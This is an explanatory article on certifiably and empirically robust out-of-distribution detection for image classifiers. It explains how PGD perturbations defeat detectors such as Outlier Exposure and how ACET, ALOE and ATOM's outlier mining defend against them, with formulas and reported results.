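# Certifiably robust out-of-distribution detection and ATOM's outlier mining

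## How small changes to an input defeat an out-of-distribution detector

An image classifier gives every input one label from a fixed list. A neural network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, will give a chimpanzee one of those ten labels, such as dog, frog or truck. Researchers call inputs from the distribution the classifier learned from in-distribution (ID), and inputs that belong to none of its classes out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and flags OOD inputs, so the surrounding system can call in a person or fall back to a safe state.

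Most detectors compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. A very small change to an image can change that score a great deal. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the consequence with a traffic-sign system. The camera captures a picture of a mailbox, which the detector should reject. After a slight, deliberate change to the pixels, the detector accepts the picture, and the sign classifier, which labels whatever it receives, reports a speed limit of 70. Chen and colleagues distinguish this attack, which targets the detector, from the better-known adversarial example, which targets the class label.

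### Confidence as a detection score

The simplest detector reuses the classifier itself. For $K$ classes the last layer of the network produces $K$ real numbers $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\exp f_1(x)+\dots+\exp f_K(x)},\qquad \mathrm{Conf}(x)=\max\{p_1(x),\dots,p_K(x)\}.$$

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using it as the detection score. This method, the maximum-softmax baseline, accepts an input when the confidence is high and rejects it when the confidence is low.

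A classifier's confidence is misleading if read as a probability, largely because softmax exponentiates the logits. With ten classes and equal logits, the confidence is 0.10. Raising one logit by 2 increases it to 0.45, and raising it by 5 increases it to 0.94. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The baseline often works anyway, because detection only requires in-distribution inputs to receive higher confidence than out-of-distribution ones. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, far above the 10% of a uniform guess, but a random CIFAR-10 image still received higher confidence than a random scene in 95% of pairs.

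Outlier Exposure widens the gap by training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a large auxiliary dataset of images outside the classifier's task and used them as outliers, meaning OOD examples for training as distinct from the OOD inputs of the later test. For a classifier with softmax confidence the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z)\Big].$$

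The first term is ordinary classification loss on labelled ID images. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output on an outlier, which is lowest when every class has probability $1/K$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images. For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web photographs, after Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR pictures it contained.

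Ten epochs of this fine-tuning raised the average pairwise ranking score from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The test images came from datasets not used to train the network. Real variety in the outliers seems to matter. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD inputs no better than before.

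### Finding the perturbation

The outlier term in that loss constrains the network's output at each unmodified outlier. It does not constrain the output at nearby inputs, and an attacker can search those for one that fools the detector.

To say what "a short distance" means, one fixes a threat model, a rule for which changes the attacker may make. The usual one here is the $\ell_\infty$ ball around the image $x$. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 it is

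$$B(x,\epsilon)=\Big\{x'\in[0,1]^d:\ \max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon\Big\}.$$

The attacker may change every pixel value by up to the perturbation radius $\epsilon$, as long as the result is still a valid image. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) use a radius of 0.01 for CIFAR-10, which is about two and a half of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, and note that such changes are hardly visible. Chen and colleagues allow 8/255, or about 0.031.

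Small changes suffice because their effects add up across many input values. A CIFAR image has $32\times32\times3=3072$ values. As an invented example, suppose all ten logits start out equal, and the gap between one of them and the other nine has an average absolute slope of 0.05 across the input values. If the network is roughly linear over so short a distance, moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that widens the gap adds only about 0.0016 per value on average. Together, these changes widen the gap by $3072\times0.05\times8/255\approx4.8$, which raises the confidence from 0.10 to about 0.93.

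Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find the favourable directions. Despite the name, an attacker uses it to climb. Write $J$ for the quantity to maximise and $\alpha$ for the step size; then

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla J\big(x^{(t)}\big)\Big).$$

The gradient shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value raises $J$. The attack uses only the gradient's sign because each value has its own limit, so the best small step changes every value by the full amount allowed. The projection $\Pi$ then clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. The attacker repeats this, usually from a random starting point inside the ball, and can keep the best image found. This is a white-box attack because it requires the network's weights.

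Chen and colleagues ran 40 such steps of size 1/255. To attack Outlier Exposure, they set $J$ to the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, so the attack increased the quantity that training had reduced. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the detector wrongly accepted 3.66% of unperturbed OOD images and 99.94% of perturbed ones. The ranking score, averaged over six OOD datasets, fell from 98.82% to 0.34%, where random guessing would score 50%. At 0.34%, the detector ranks a perturbed OOD image as more like CIFAR-10 than an actual CIFAR-10 image in all but about one pair in 300.

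How badly the detector fails depends on the ID dataset. With CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues measured a rise in false acceptances from 49.21% to 100%. With SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that differ more clearly from other photographs, false acceptances rose from 0.60% to 69.36%.

The attack also works at a smaller radius. Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked their own Outlier Exposure network for CIFAR-10 at radius 0.01, and its ranking score against house numbers fell from 97.6% to 3.7%. Against uniform noise it fell only from 98.7% to 75.7%, so testing robustness with noise as the OOD input makes a detector look much better than it is. They also show a picture of a chimpanzee from CIFAR-100 on which a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier is overconfident. The Outlier Exposure network has low confidence on the original picture, as intended, but becomes overconfident once they optimise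 the picture within a radius of 0.01.

### Training against the attack, and proving a limit

An obvious response is to put the attack into the training loop. Adversarial training replaces the loss at each training input by the worst loss in its neighbourhood. For outliers that gives

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\Big[\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}}(z')\Big],$$

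where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}}$ for a loss that is small when the network treats $z'$ as OOD. In each round PGD looks for a perturbed outlier with high loss, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss at that perturbed outlier.

The worst perturbation changes with the weights, so it is not obvious that this second step helps with the nested problem. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which treats classification, justifies the step with Danskin's theorem. For continuously differentiable functions, the theorem guarantees that the gradient at an inner maximiser gives a descent direction for the whole nested problem. Networks with the common ReLU activation aren't continuously differentiable, and PGD finds only approximate maximisers, so in practice the theorem is more a reason to expect success than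 a proof of it.

Bitterwolf and colleagues compare their method with Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training (ACET), a version of adversarial training for OOD detection that lowers the network's confidence at the worst perturbation PGD finds around each outlier. Adversarial Training with informative Outlier Mining (ATOM) gives the network an extra class for outliers and trains it on selected hard ones.

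Both have the same weakness, because the maximum in the formula ranges over every image in the ball and PGD checks only a few dozen of them. The largest value it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. A network that resists forty steps of PGD is empirically robust, meaning it resists the attacks someone has tried, but a better search may still succeed.

A certificate is a proved upper limit on the score over the whole ball, so it holds for any attack within the ball, known or unknown. Bitterwolf and colleagues compute one using interval bounds, which carry lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. For one of their classifiers, they prove that the confidence stays below 22.7% for every class and every image within 0.01 of the chimpanzee image. With ten classes, a completely uncertain classifier would give each class 10%.

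### Why only OOD inputs get protection

ATOM and the certified methods constrain the detector's score around OOD inputs, but they guarantee nothing for perturbed in-distribution inputs. The detector may reject a perturbed but genuine traffic sign, or accept it while the classifier misreads it.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) gives two reasons for seeking robustness only around OOD inputs. The first is that the right answer is clearer there. An OOD input is by definition far in meaning from anything in the classifier's task, so an imperceptible change should never make it in-distribution, and the detector should reject every input in the ball around it. Around an ID input, the right answer can depend on the kind of change. A photo of a dog with a little camera noise could well have appeared in the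 training data, but a perturbation of the same size computed pixel by pixel may be so untypical that the detector would be right to reject the result. The second reason is that robustness around ID inputs usually reduces accuracy on clean ones, and Meinke and colleagues wanted a method that preserves the classifier's ordinary performance.

The loss of accuracy can be large. Bitterwolf and colleagues quote 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an earlier classifier with interval-bound certificates around ID inputs at radius 2/255. Their own network, with certificates around OOD inputs at a slightly larger radius, reaches 90.1%.

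ROWL (Robust Open-World Deep Learning), one of the methods Chen and colleagues compared, trains adversarially on both ID and OOD images. It accepted 25.03% of unperturbed OOD images and 99.98% of attacked ones. This is weak evidence against such training, because ROWL trained on only 5,000 outliers for CIFAR-10, while ATOM drew 100,000 in every epoch.

The argument about meaning is persuasive, but it leaves a practical problem open, because an attacker in the street can put a sticker on a sign as easily as on a mailbox. If the detector rejects the altered sign, the rejection at least signals a problem. If the detector accepts the sign and the classifier misclassifies it, the result is an ordinary adversarial example, which a robust OOD detector isn't designed to prevent.

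### Measuring detection under attack

Let $h$ be the detection score, oriented so that a high value means ID; confidence has this orientation already, and a score that is high for OOD inputs, such as ATOM's, needs only a minus sign. The detector accepts an input when $h$ is at least the threshold $\tau$. With ID inputs $x$ from a distribution $P$ and OOD inputs $z$ from $Q$, the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) are

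$$\mathrm{TPR}(\tau)=\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[h(x)\ge\tau\big],\qquad \mathrm{FPR}(\tau)=\Pr_{z\sim Q}\Big[\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}h(z')\ge\tau\Big].$$

Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives the clean false positive rate. The maximum applies only to OOD inputs, which is the asymmetry described above. FPR at 95% TPR is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. *ATOM* uses this measure, and so does *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which reports reducing it from 34.7% to 4.3%.

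Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their false positive rate is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two false positive rates, their 9.5% for Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 and the 3.66% from Chen and colleagues, therefore measure different errors, and the lower figure is not evidence of an improvement.

A false positive rate describes one threshold. The AUC, the area under the curve that plots true against false positive rates, covers all of them, and it equals the ranking probability used above. Meinke and colleagues define it together with a worst-case version, the WCAUC:

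$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Pr_{x\sim P,\;z\sim Q}\big[h(x)>h(z)\big],\qquad \mathrm{WCAUC}=\Pr_{x\sim P,\;z\sim Q}\Big[h(x)>\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}h(z')\Big].$$

In the worst-case version, each OOD input may move within its own ball, and the measure still averages over all OOD inputs. They point out that taking only the single worst OOD input from the whole distribution would make the measure useless, because one image with high confidence would reduce the result to nearly zero.

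Standard software counts a tie as half a win, so a classifier that returns the same confidence for every input scores 50%. Bitterwolf and colleagues count ties as losses, which gives that classifier a score of 0. Under the strict inequalities above, ties are also losses.

For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, but it is possible to trap it. Let $a(z)$ be the highest score that any attack reached in the ball around $z$, and let $u(z)$ be a certified upper limit. Then

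$$a(z)\ \le\ \max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}h(z')\ \le\ u(z).$$

Now take one pair, an ID input $x$ and an OOD input $z$. If $h(x)$ exceeds $u(z)$, it certainly exceeds the true maximum, and if it exceeds the true maximum it certainly exceeds $a(z)$. A win against the certified limit is thus a win in the worst case, and a win in the worst case is a win against the attack. Counting wins over all pairs preserves the order. The AUC computed from $u$ is the guaranteed AUC (GAUC), the one computed from $a$ is the adversarial AUC (AAUC), and

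$$\mathrm{GAUC}\ \le\ \mathrm{WCAUC}\ \le\ \mathrm{AAUC}.$$

In a small example of the counting, four ID inputs have confidences 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. The table lists the confidences of four OOD inputs before an attack, after the attack, and as certified limits. Pairing each ID input with each OOD input gives sixteen pairs.

| | OOD input A | OOD input B | OOD input C | OOD input D | Pairs won by ID | Result |
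|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 15 | AUC = 0.9375 |
| After the attack | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 9 | AAUC = 0.5625 |
| Certified limit | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 8 | GAUC = 0.50 |

On clean inputs, the ID input scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 0.60 and D scores 0.70. After the attack, the ID inputs, from most to least confident, score higher in three, three, two and one pairs, nine in total. Against the certified limits, they score higher in three, two, two and one, eight in total.

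The true worst-case AUC therefore lies between 0.50 and 0.5625. The whole difference comes from one pair, C and the ID input at 0.90. The attack brought C to 0.85, but the certificate rules out only values above 0.92, so an untried perturbation might still lift C to 0.90 or beyond. A stronger attack could find such a perturbation, or a tighter certificate could rule it out by bringing the limit for C below 0.90.

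Without a certificate, the lower end of the interval, the GAUC, is 0, because the only upper limit on confidence that holds for every network is 1, and no ID input can exceed that. This 0 reflects the lack of a certificate, not a measured failure. On CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images as OOD inputs, Bitterwolf and colleagues found an AAUC of 74.5% for ACET and 11.0% for Outlier Exposure, with a GAUC of 0 for both. The attack alone proves that Outlier Exposure's worst case is bad, but ACET's could be anywhere from 0 to 74.5%.

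The ordering of the three quantities is guaranteed only when they are computed on the same images. Attacks are slow, so Bitterwolf and colleagues ran theirs on at most 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, but they computed the certified limits on the full test sets. Sampling error can therefore affect their comparison slightly.

Attacks and certificates also bound the worst-case false positive rate, but here attacks give the lower bound and certificates the upper one. In the example, a threshold that accepts at least 95% of the four ID inputs has to accept all four, so it sits at 0.60. That threshold accepts one of the four clean OOD inputs, and three after the attack, so the worst-case rate is at least 75%. Only three of the certified limits are above 0.60, so the rate is also at most 75%. The worst-case false positive rate at that threshold is therefore exactly 75%, even though the worst-case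 AUC remains uncertain.

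## Training a detector with ATOM

ATOM trains a network on outliers that an attack has altered. It selects those outliers by a ranking that it recomputes every epoch, and this selection is its main addition to earlier methods. ACET had already trained on altered noise images in 2018, and ALOE, from the same five researchers as ATOM, alters both the outliers and the in-distribution images.

### Low confidence around noise: ACET

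*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on the network, multiplying almost any input by a growing factor makes a ReLU network's confidence approach 1. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each of them. As the factor grows, the scaled input eventually stays inside a single region, where the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the factor.

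Real images can't lie far along such a ray because their pixel values can't exceed 1, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues still concluded from it that rescaling the softmax after training can't detect inputs far along the ray, so they changed the training itself.

ACET adds a penalty on the highest confidence in the neighbourhood of each outlier $z$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{noise}}}\Big[\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}\ \max_{k}\ \log p_k(z')\Big].$$

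The quantity inside the brackets is the logarithm of the confidence at the worst point in the ball. It is lowest when every class has probability $1/K$ there.

Hein and colleagues used synthetic outliers. Half were training images with shuffled pixels, and half were uniform random noise. They blurred both kinds to add some coarse structure, then stretched the contrast back to the full range. These outliers made up half of every batch, and PGD took 40 steps within a radius of 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 that ATOM uses. A ball this wide is safe around noise, since an altered noise image still looks nothing like a photograph of a frog. Around a natural photograph, it might contain images that do belong to a class, and the two terms of the loss would then conflict.

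To measure the effect of the inner attack, they also trained a network on the same noise without the attack, a method they call CEDA. On fresh noise, both CIFAR-10 networks had an average confidence of 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. After 200 steps of PGD on the noise, average confidence was 98.5% for the CEDA network and 11.2% for the ACET network. The ACET network's test error on CIFAR-10 was 8.44%, close to an ordinary network's 8.87%.

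Noise is a poor substitute for photographs in training, however. ACET raised the AUC from 0.850 to 0.981 when the OOD inputs were unperturbed house numbers. On CIFAR-100 images, which resemble CIFAR-10 much more closely, the AUC was 0.856 after ordinary training and 0.852 after ACET. When Chen and colleagues later compared ACET with ATOM, they trained ACET on photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images instead of noise and reduced the radius to 8/255, so their version is a stronger baseline than the original would have been.

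### Perturbing both sides: ALOE

ALOE, short for Adversarial Learning with inlier and Outlier Exposure, takes its outliers from the same collection of web photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, argue that an attacker can do harm in either direction. Making the detector accept a mailbox is one way, and making it reject a real stop sign is another, because the car may then fail to take the right action. This is a fair objection to protecting only the OOD side. ALOE answers it by putting a maximum in both terms of the loss:

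$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)}\big[-\log p_y(x')\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z')\Big].$$

This loss adds the two maxima to the Outlier Exposure loss, so the network has to classify each ID image correctly at its worst perturbation and keep its predictions close to uniform at the worst perturbation of each outlier. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5, as in Outlier Exposure.

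The default radius was only 1/255, a single brightness step per pixel value. At test time the attack perturbed both ID and OOD images, pushing ID images towards uniform output and OOD images towards high confidence. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure accepted 4.47% of OOD images before this attack and 99.99% after it, while ALOE accepted 5.47% before and 53.99% after. On German traffic signs, a task much closer to the motivating example, ALOE accepted 0.66% of attacked OOD images. When the radius was raised to 4/255, ALOE accepted 16.10% on traffic signs and 82.53% on CIFAR-10.

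Chen and colleagues also tested ALOE with parts removed. A CIFAR-10 network trained on perturbed ID images and no outliers accepted 98.44% of attacked OOD images. Adding unperturbed outliers lowered this to 88.91%, and perturbing those outliers too, as the full ALOE method does, lowered it to 53.99%. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) suggests the first figure is so high because ordinary adversarial training includes no information about outliers, so it makes the network robust only on the classes it was trained on.

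Perturbing the ID images during training, which ALOE does and ATOM doesn't, also makes the classifier more robust to attacks on the class label. Under such an attack at radius 1/255, ALOE's CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 84.02% of images, while an ordinary classifier was right on 25.38%. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly on CIFAR-10, from 94.08% to 93.89%, and more on CIFAR-100, from 75.26% to 71.62%.

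The ALOE figures can't be compared with ATOM's. The radius differs, and the ALOE test perturbs ID images, so the threshold has to accept 95% of *attacked* ID images, which is a stricter requirement. Chen and colleagues compared ATOM with eight other methods, but not with ALOE.

### A class for outliers

ATOM returns to perturbing only outliers. ACET and ALOE train a $K$-class network to assign outliers roughly equal probabilities across the classes. ATOM instead adds a class for inputs that belong to none of the $K$ classes, so a CIFAR-10 network has eleven outputs. Softmax turns these outputs into probabilities $F_1(x),\dots,F_{K+1}(x)$, and the last one, $F_{K+1}(x)$, is the OOD score.

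One advantage of the extra class is that it separates ambiguous inputs from outliers. A $K$-class network has low confidence on both a blurry picture that might be a cat or a dog and a picture of a mailbox. With the extra class, the network can split its probability between cat and dog for the blurry picture and put it on the outlier class for the mailbox.

The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\big[-\log F_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{mined}}}\Big[\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}-\log F_{K+1}(z')\Big],$$

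where $D_{\mathrm{mined}}$ is the set of outliers selected for the current epoch. Both terms are ordinary cross-entropy, the second with "outlier" as the correct label. The loss on an outlier is large when its OOD score is small, so the inner maximisation looks for the perturbation that makes the outlier look most like an ID image.

In practice, Chen and colleagues use PGD to attack only half of the outliers in each minibatch, so that the network performs well on both clean and attacked images. Each batch contains 128 outliers, 64 of which are attacked, and 64 ID images, which are never perturbed. In effect, the training minimises the average of the clean and attacked outlier losses.

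After training, the detector compares the OOD score with a threshold $\gamma$:

$$\text{reject } x \text{ if } F_{K+1}(x)\ge\gamma,\qquad\text{otherwise label it}\quad \arg\max_{k\le K}F_k(x).$$

The label comes from the first $K$ classes only. The threshold is chosen using ID data, typically so that the detector accepts 95% of them, and it need not be near one half. If 95% of ID images have an OOD score below 0.02, the threshold is 0.02, and the detector rejects an image with a score of 0.05 even if the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9.

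An attack on this detector has to lower the probability of the extra "outlier" class. The attack used on Outlier Exposure, which pushes the network away from a uniform output, could instead raise it. The test attack therefore maximises $-\log F_{K+1}$, the same quantity as in training. *HALO* (2025), which proposes a later robust detector, also adapts its attack on ATOM to target this probability.

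### Mining the outliers

Most images in a large web collection are easy to tell apart from CIFAR-10, and a network soon learns very little from them because their gradients become small. The derivative of $-\log F_{K+1}$ with respect to the outlier logit is $F_{K+1}-1$, which has size 0.5 for an outlier with a score of 0.5 but only 0.001 for one with a score of 0.999. An attack can make an easy outlier harder, but many remain easy even at their worst perturbation.

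Chen and colleagues checked how common easy outliers are. They trained the same kind of network on randomly drawn outliers for 100 epochs and, at epoch 30, used it to score 400,000 random images from the auxiliary dataset. Most scores were close to 1, and longer training made this more pronounced.

ATOM therefore ranks candidates before it trains on them. With the settings for CIFAR-10, each epoch goes as follows.

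1. Draw $N=400{,}000$ images at random from the auxiliary dataset.
2. Compute the OOD score of each with the current network, without any attack.
3. Sort the images by score, lowest first, so that those the network finds most like CIFAR-10 come at the top.
4. Skip the first $qN$ images. With $q=0.125$, these are the 50,000 lowest scores.
5. Keep the next $n=100{,}000$ images, in positions 50,001 to 150,000, and discard the 250,000 easier ones below them.
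6. Train for one epoch on the ID images and these outliers, with PGD applied to half of each outlier batch.

The next epoch uses a new random draw and the updated network. The ranking changes as the network improves, so an image that was hard in epoch 20 may be too easy to be selected in epoch 60. In the first epoch, the ranking means little because the network is still untrained.

The parameter $q$ sets how hard the selected outliers are. It skips the very top of the list because some of those images may really belong to a CIFAR-10 class, and labelling them "outlier" would teach the network the wrong thing. Its upper limit follows from counting. The selection ends at position $qN+n$, which can't exceed $N$, so

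$$q\le 1-\frac{n}{N}=1-\frac{100{,}000}{400{,}000}=0.75.$$

At $q=0.75$, the procedure skips 300,000 images and trains on the last 100,000, which are the easiest quarter of the draw. A value of 0.8 would leave only 80,000 images. Chen and colleagues chose $q=0.125$ for CIFAR-10 and $q=0.5$ for CIFAR-100 using separate validation images from the same web collection.

ATOM ranks outliers by their clean scores but computes the loss from their scores after an attack. The mining will therefore pass over an outlier with a high clean score, even though it may be easy to perturb into looking like an ID image. Ranking by the attacked score would catch such outliers, but it would require running PGD on all 400,000 candidates in every epoch.

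### Settings and cost

The main experiments use a 100-layer DenseNet, a convolutional network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers. Training lasts 100 epochs for both CIFAR datasets. Each epoch uses 50,000 ID images in batches of 64 and 100,000 outliers in batches of 128, so both sets run out after about 781 batches. Over the full training run, the network scores 40 million drawn images and trains on 10 million of them.

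The training attack has a radius of 8/255 and takes five steps of 2/255 from a random starting point. It is fairly weak because five steps can move a pixel value by at most 10/255, while the ball is 16/255 wide, so some starting points leave part of the ball out of reach. The test attack takes 40 steps of 1/255, which is enough to cross the whole ball.

Even a weak attack takes a lot of compute when it is repeated for many outliers. Each PGD step requires a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Attacking 50,000 outliers per epoch, with five steps each, adds 250,000 passes in each direction. The ranking adds another 400,000 forward passes. Chen and colleagues consider this overhead relatively low because the candidates can be scored in parallel.

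ATOM takes an estimated 21 hours to train on average on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, compared with 5 hours for Outlier Exposure, 17 for ACET, and 2.5 for an ordinary classifier. The difference disappears after training because the finished detector needs one forward pass per image and has only one more output than an ordinary classifier.

The weight $\lambda$ on the outlier term was set to 1 for every dataset for simplicity, though this was not the best value for CIFAR-10. Doubling it there reduced the false positive rate under attack from 20.55% to 14.01% and raised the rate on clean inputs only from 1.69% to 1.89%. At $\lambda=0.01$, which nearly removes the outlier term, the rate under attack was 51.09%.

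### Results on four kinds of OOD input

Chen and colleagues tested each detector on six OOD datasets: house numbers, textures, and four sets of scene photographs. Besides clean images and the $\ell_\infty$ attack, they used common corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects. With 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, each image has 75 corrupted versions, and they kept the one that looked most like an ID image to the detector. An attacker can find this version using the detector's output, without access to the network's weights. The hardest test applies the worst corruption and then runs the $\ell_\infty$ attack on the result.

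The table gives the false positive rates that they report at 95% TPR, averaged over the six datasets.

| ID dataset | Method | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ attack | Corruptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 3.66% | 99.94% | 56.25% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 12.28% | 74.45% | 66.93% | 96.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 1.69% | 20.55% | 25.26% | 38.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 49.21% | 100.00% | 99.96% | 100.00% |
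| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 50.93% | 76.27% | 99.53% | 99.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 32.30% | 38.72% | 93.15% | 93.44% |

On CIFAR-10, ATOM has the lowest rate in every column, and its robustness does not worsen clean detection. It also does better on corruptions than the other two methods, although none of the three was trained on corrupted images.

On CIFAR-100, by contrast, most of ATOM's errors under the $\ell_\infty$ attack are ordinary detection failures. It accepts almost a third of OOD images without an attack, and the attack adds only about six percentage points. With corruptions, it still accepts 93.15%. When house numbers are the ID dataset, ATOM accepts 7.02% of OOD images after the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 5.47% after corruptions, but 96.33% after both. A heavy corruption can change an image by far more than 8/255 per pixel value, and the training objective doesn't constrain the detector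 that far from the outliers.

The rates behind the average of 20.55% vary widely across the six test sets. ATOM accepted 0.38% of attacked images from LSUN-crop, a set of small patches cut from scene photographs. It accepted 52.76% from LSUN-resize, which contains whole scenes shrunk to the same size, and 52.48% from iSUN, another set of scenes. These two sets account for about 85% of the average, and the mean rate for the other four is about 4.5%. This weakness doesn't show in the clean results, where ATOM accepted fewer than 1% of unperturbed images from either set. Someone who deploys such a detector can't assume that the average applies to the OOD inputs they will meet.

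An attack of 40 steps from one starting point did not find every weakness. With 100 steps and five random restarts, ATOM's false positive rate rose to 26.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.72% to 45.11% on CIFAR-100, and its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.94% to 83.78%. ACET's false positive rates were still much higher, at 76.66% and 87.13%. All of these false positive rates are lower limits on the true worst case, and later tests by other researchers gave weaker results for ATOM.

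The size of ATOM's lead also depends on the network. With a WideResNet, which has fewer layers but more channels in each, the rates under the $\ell_\infty$ attack on CIFAR-10 were 33.66% for ATOM and 40.22% for ACET, a gap of less than seven percentage points compared with 54 for DenseNet. On CIFAR-100, the gap was wider with WideResNet than with DenseNet, at 44.30% for ATOM and 95.66% for ACET. Chen and colleagues ran every experiment once, with a fixed random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of this variation comes from the architecture rather than chance. ATOM did better in all of these comparisons, so the evidence that it leads is stronger than the evidence for how large its lead is.

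### Removing one part at a time

ATOM differs from Outlier Exposure in several ways, so Chen and colleagues trained two reduced versions, both with the extra class. One keeps the adversarial training but draws its outliers at random. The other, NTOM (Natural Training with informative Outlier Mining), keeps the mining but omits the adversarial training.

| ID dataset | Version | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ attack | Corruptions | Both |
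|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No mining | 2.65% | 44.31% | 42.28% | 65.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | No adversarial training (NTOM) | 1.87% | 99.90% | 30.58% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 1.69% | 20.55% | 25.26% | 38.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | No mining | 51.50% | 70.33% | 99.70% | 99.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | No adversarial training (NTOM) | 36.94% | 99.97% | 98.17% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 32.30% | 38.72% | 93.15% | 93.44% |

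Without adversarial training, mining outliers does not protect the detector against the $\ell_\infty$ attack. NTOM, which uses mining alone, has a false positive rate of 99.90% under this attack and is as easy to fool as Outlier Exposure. With adversarial training, mining cuts the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 44.31% to 20.55%.

Mining matters more than adversarial training for clean and corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, it accounts for most of the improvement on clean images, since NTOM reaches 36.94% and the version without mining stays at 51.50%. On CIFAR-10 corruptions, NTOM's 30.58% is close to ATOM's 25.26%. The resistance to corruptions, which Chen and colleagues call somewhat surprising, therefore seems to come mostly from training on harder outliers and only a little from perturbing them.

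The version without mining is also a useful comparison for ACET. Both train on random photographs with the same attack at the same radius, and the main difference is that ACET has no extra class. Under the $\ell_\infty$ attack on CIFAR-10, the version with the extra class has a much better false positive rate than ACET (44.31% against 74.45%) but a worse AUC (68.64% against 78.05%).

The two measures can disagree because the false positive rate counts only how many attacked images cross the threshold, while the AUC also depends on how far they cross it. The two figures imply that an attacked image that gets past the version without mining looks, on average, more in-distribution than roughly two thirds of real CIFAR-10 images, compared with fewer than a third for one that gets past ACET. Attacks on ACET succeed more often but by a smaller margin, so a stricter threshold would stop many of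 them, though it would also reject more ID images. Mining improves on both, with an AUC of 88.94% for the full method.

ACET used equal batches of 128 ID images and 128 outliers, so it saw only about half as many outliers per epoch. This may explain part of its disadvantage.

### Accuracy on in-distribution images

Chen and colleagues found no sign that ATOM makes the classifier less accurate, even though the detector and classifier share a network. ATOM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.20%, compared with 94.39% for an ordinary network, 94.79% for Outlier Exposure and 91.48% for ACET. On CIFAR-100 it was 75.06%, compared with 75.05% for an ordinary network. These figures measure only the choice among the $K$ classes on clean images, as if the detector had accepted every image.

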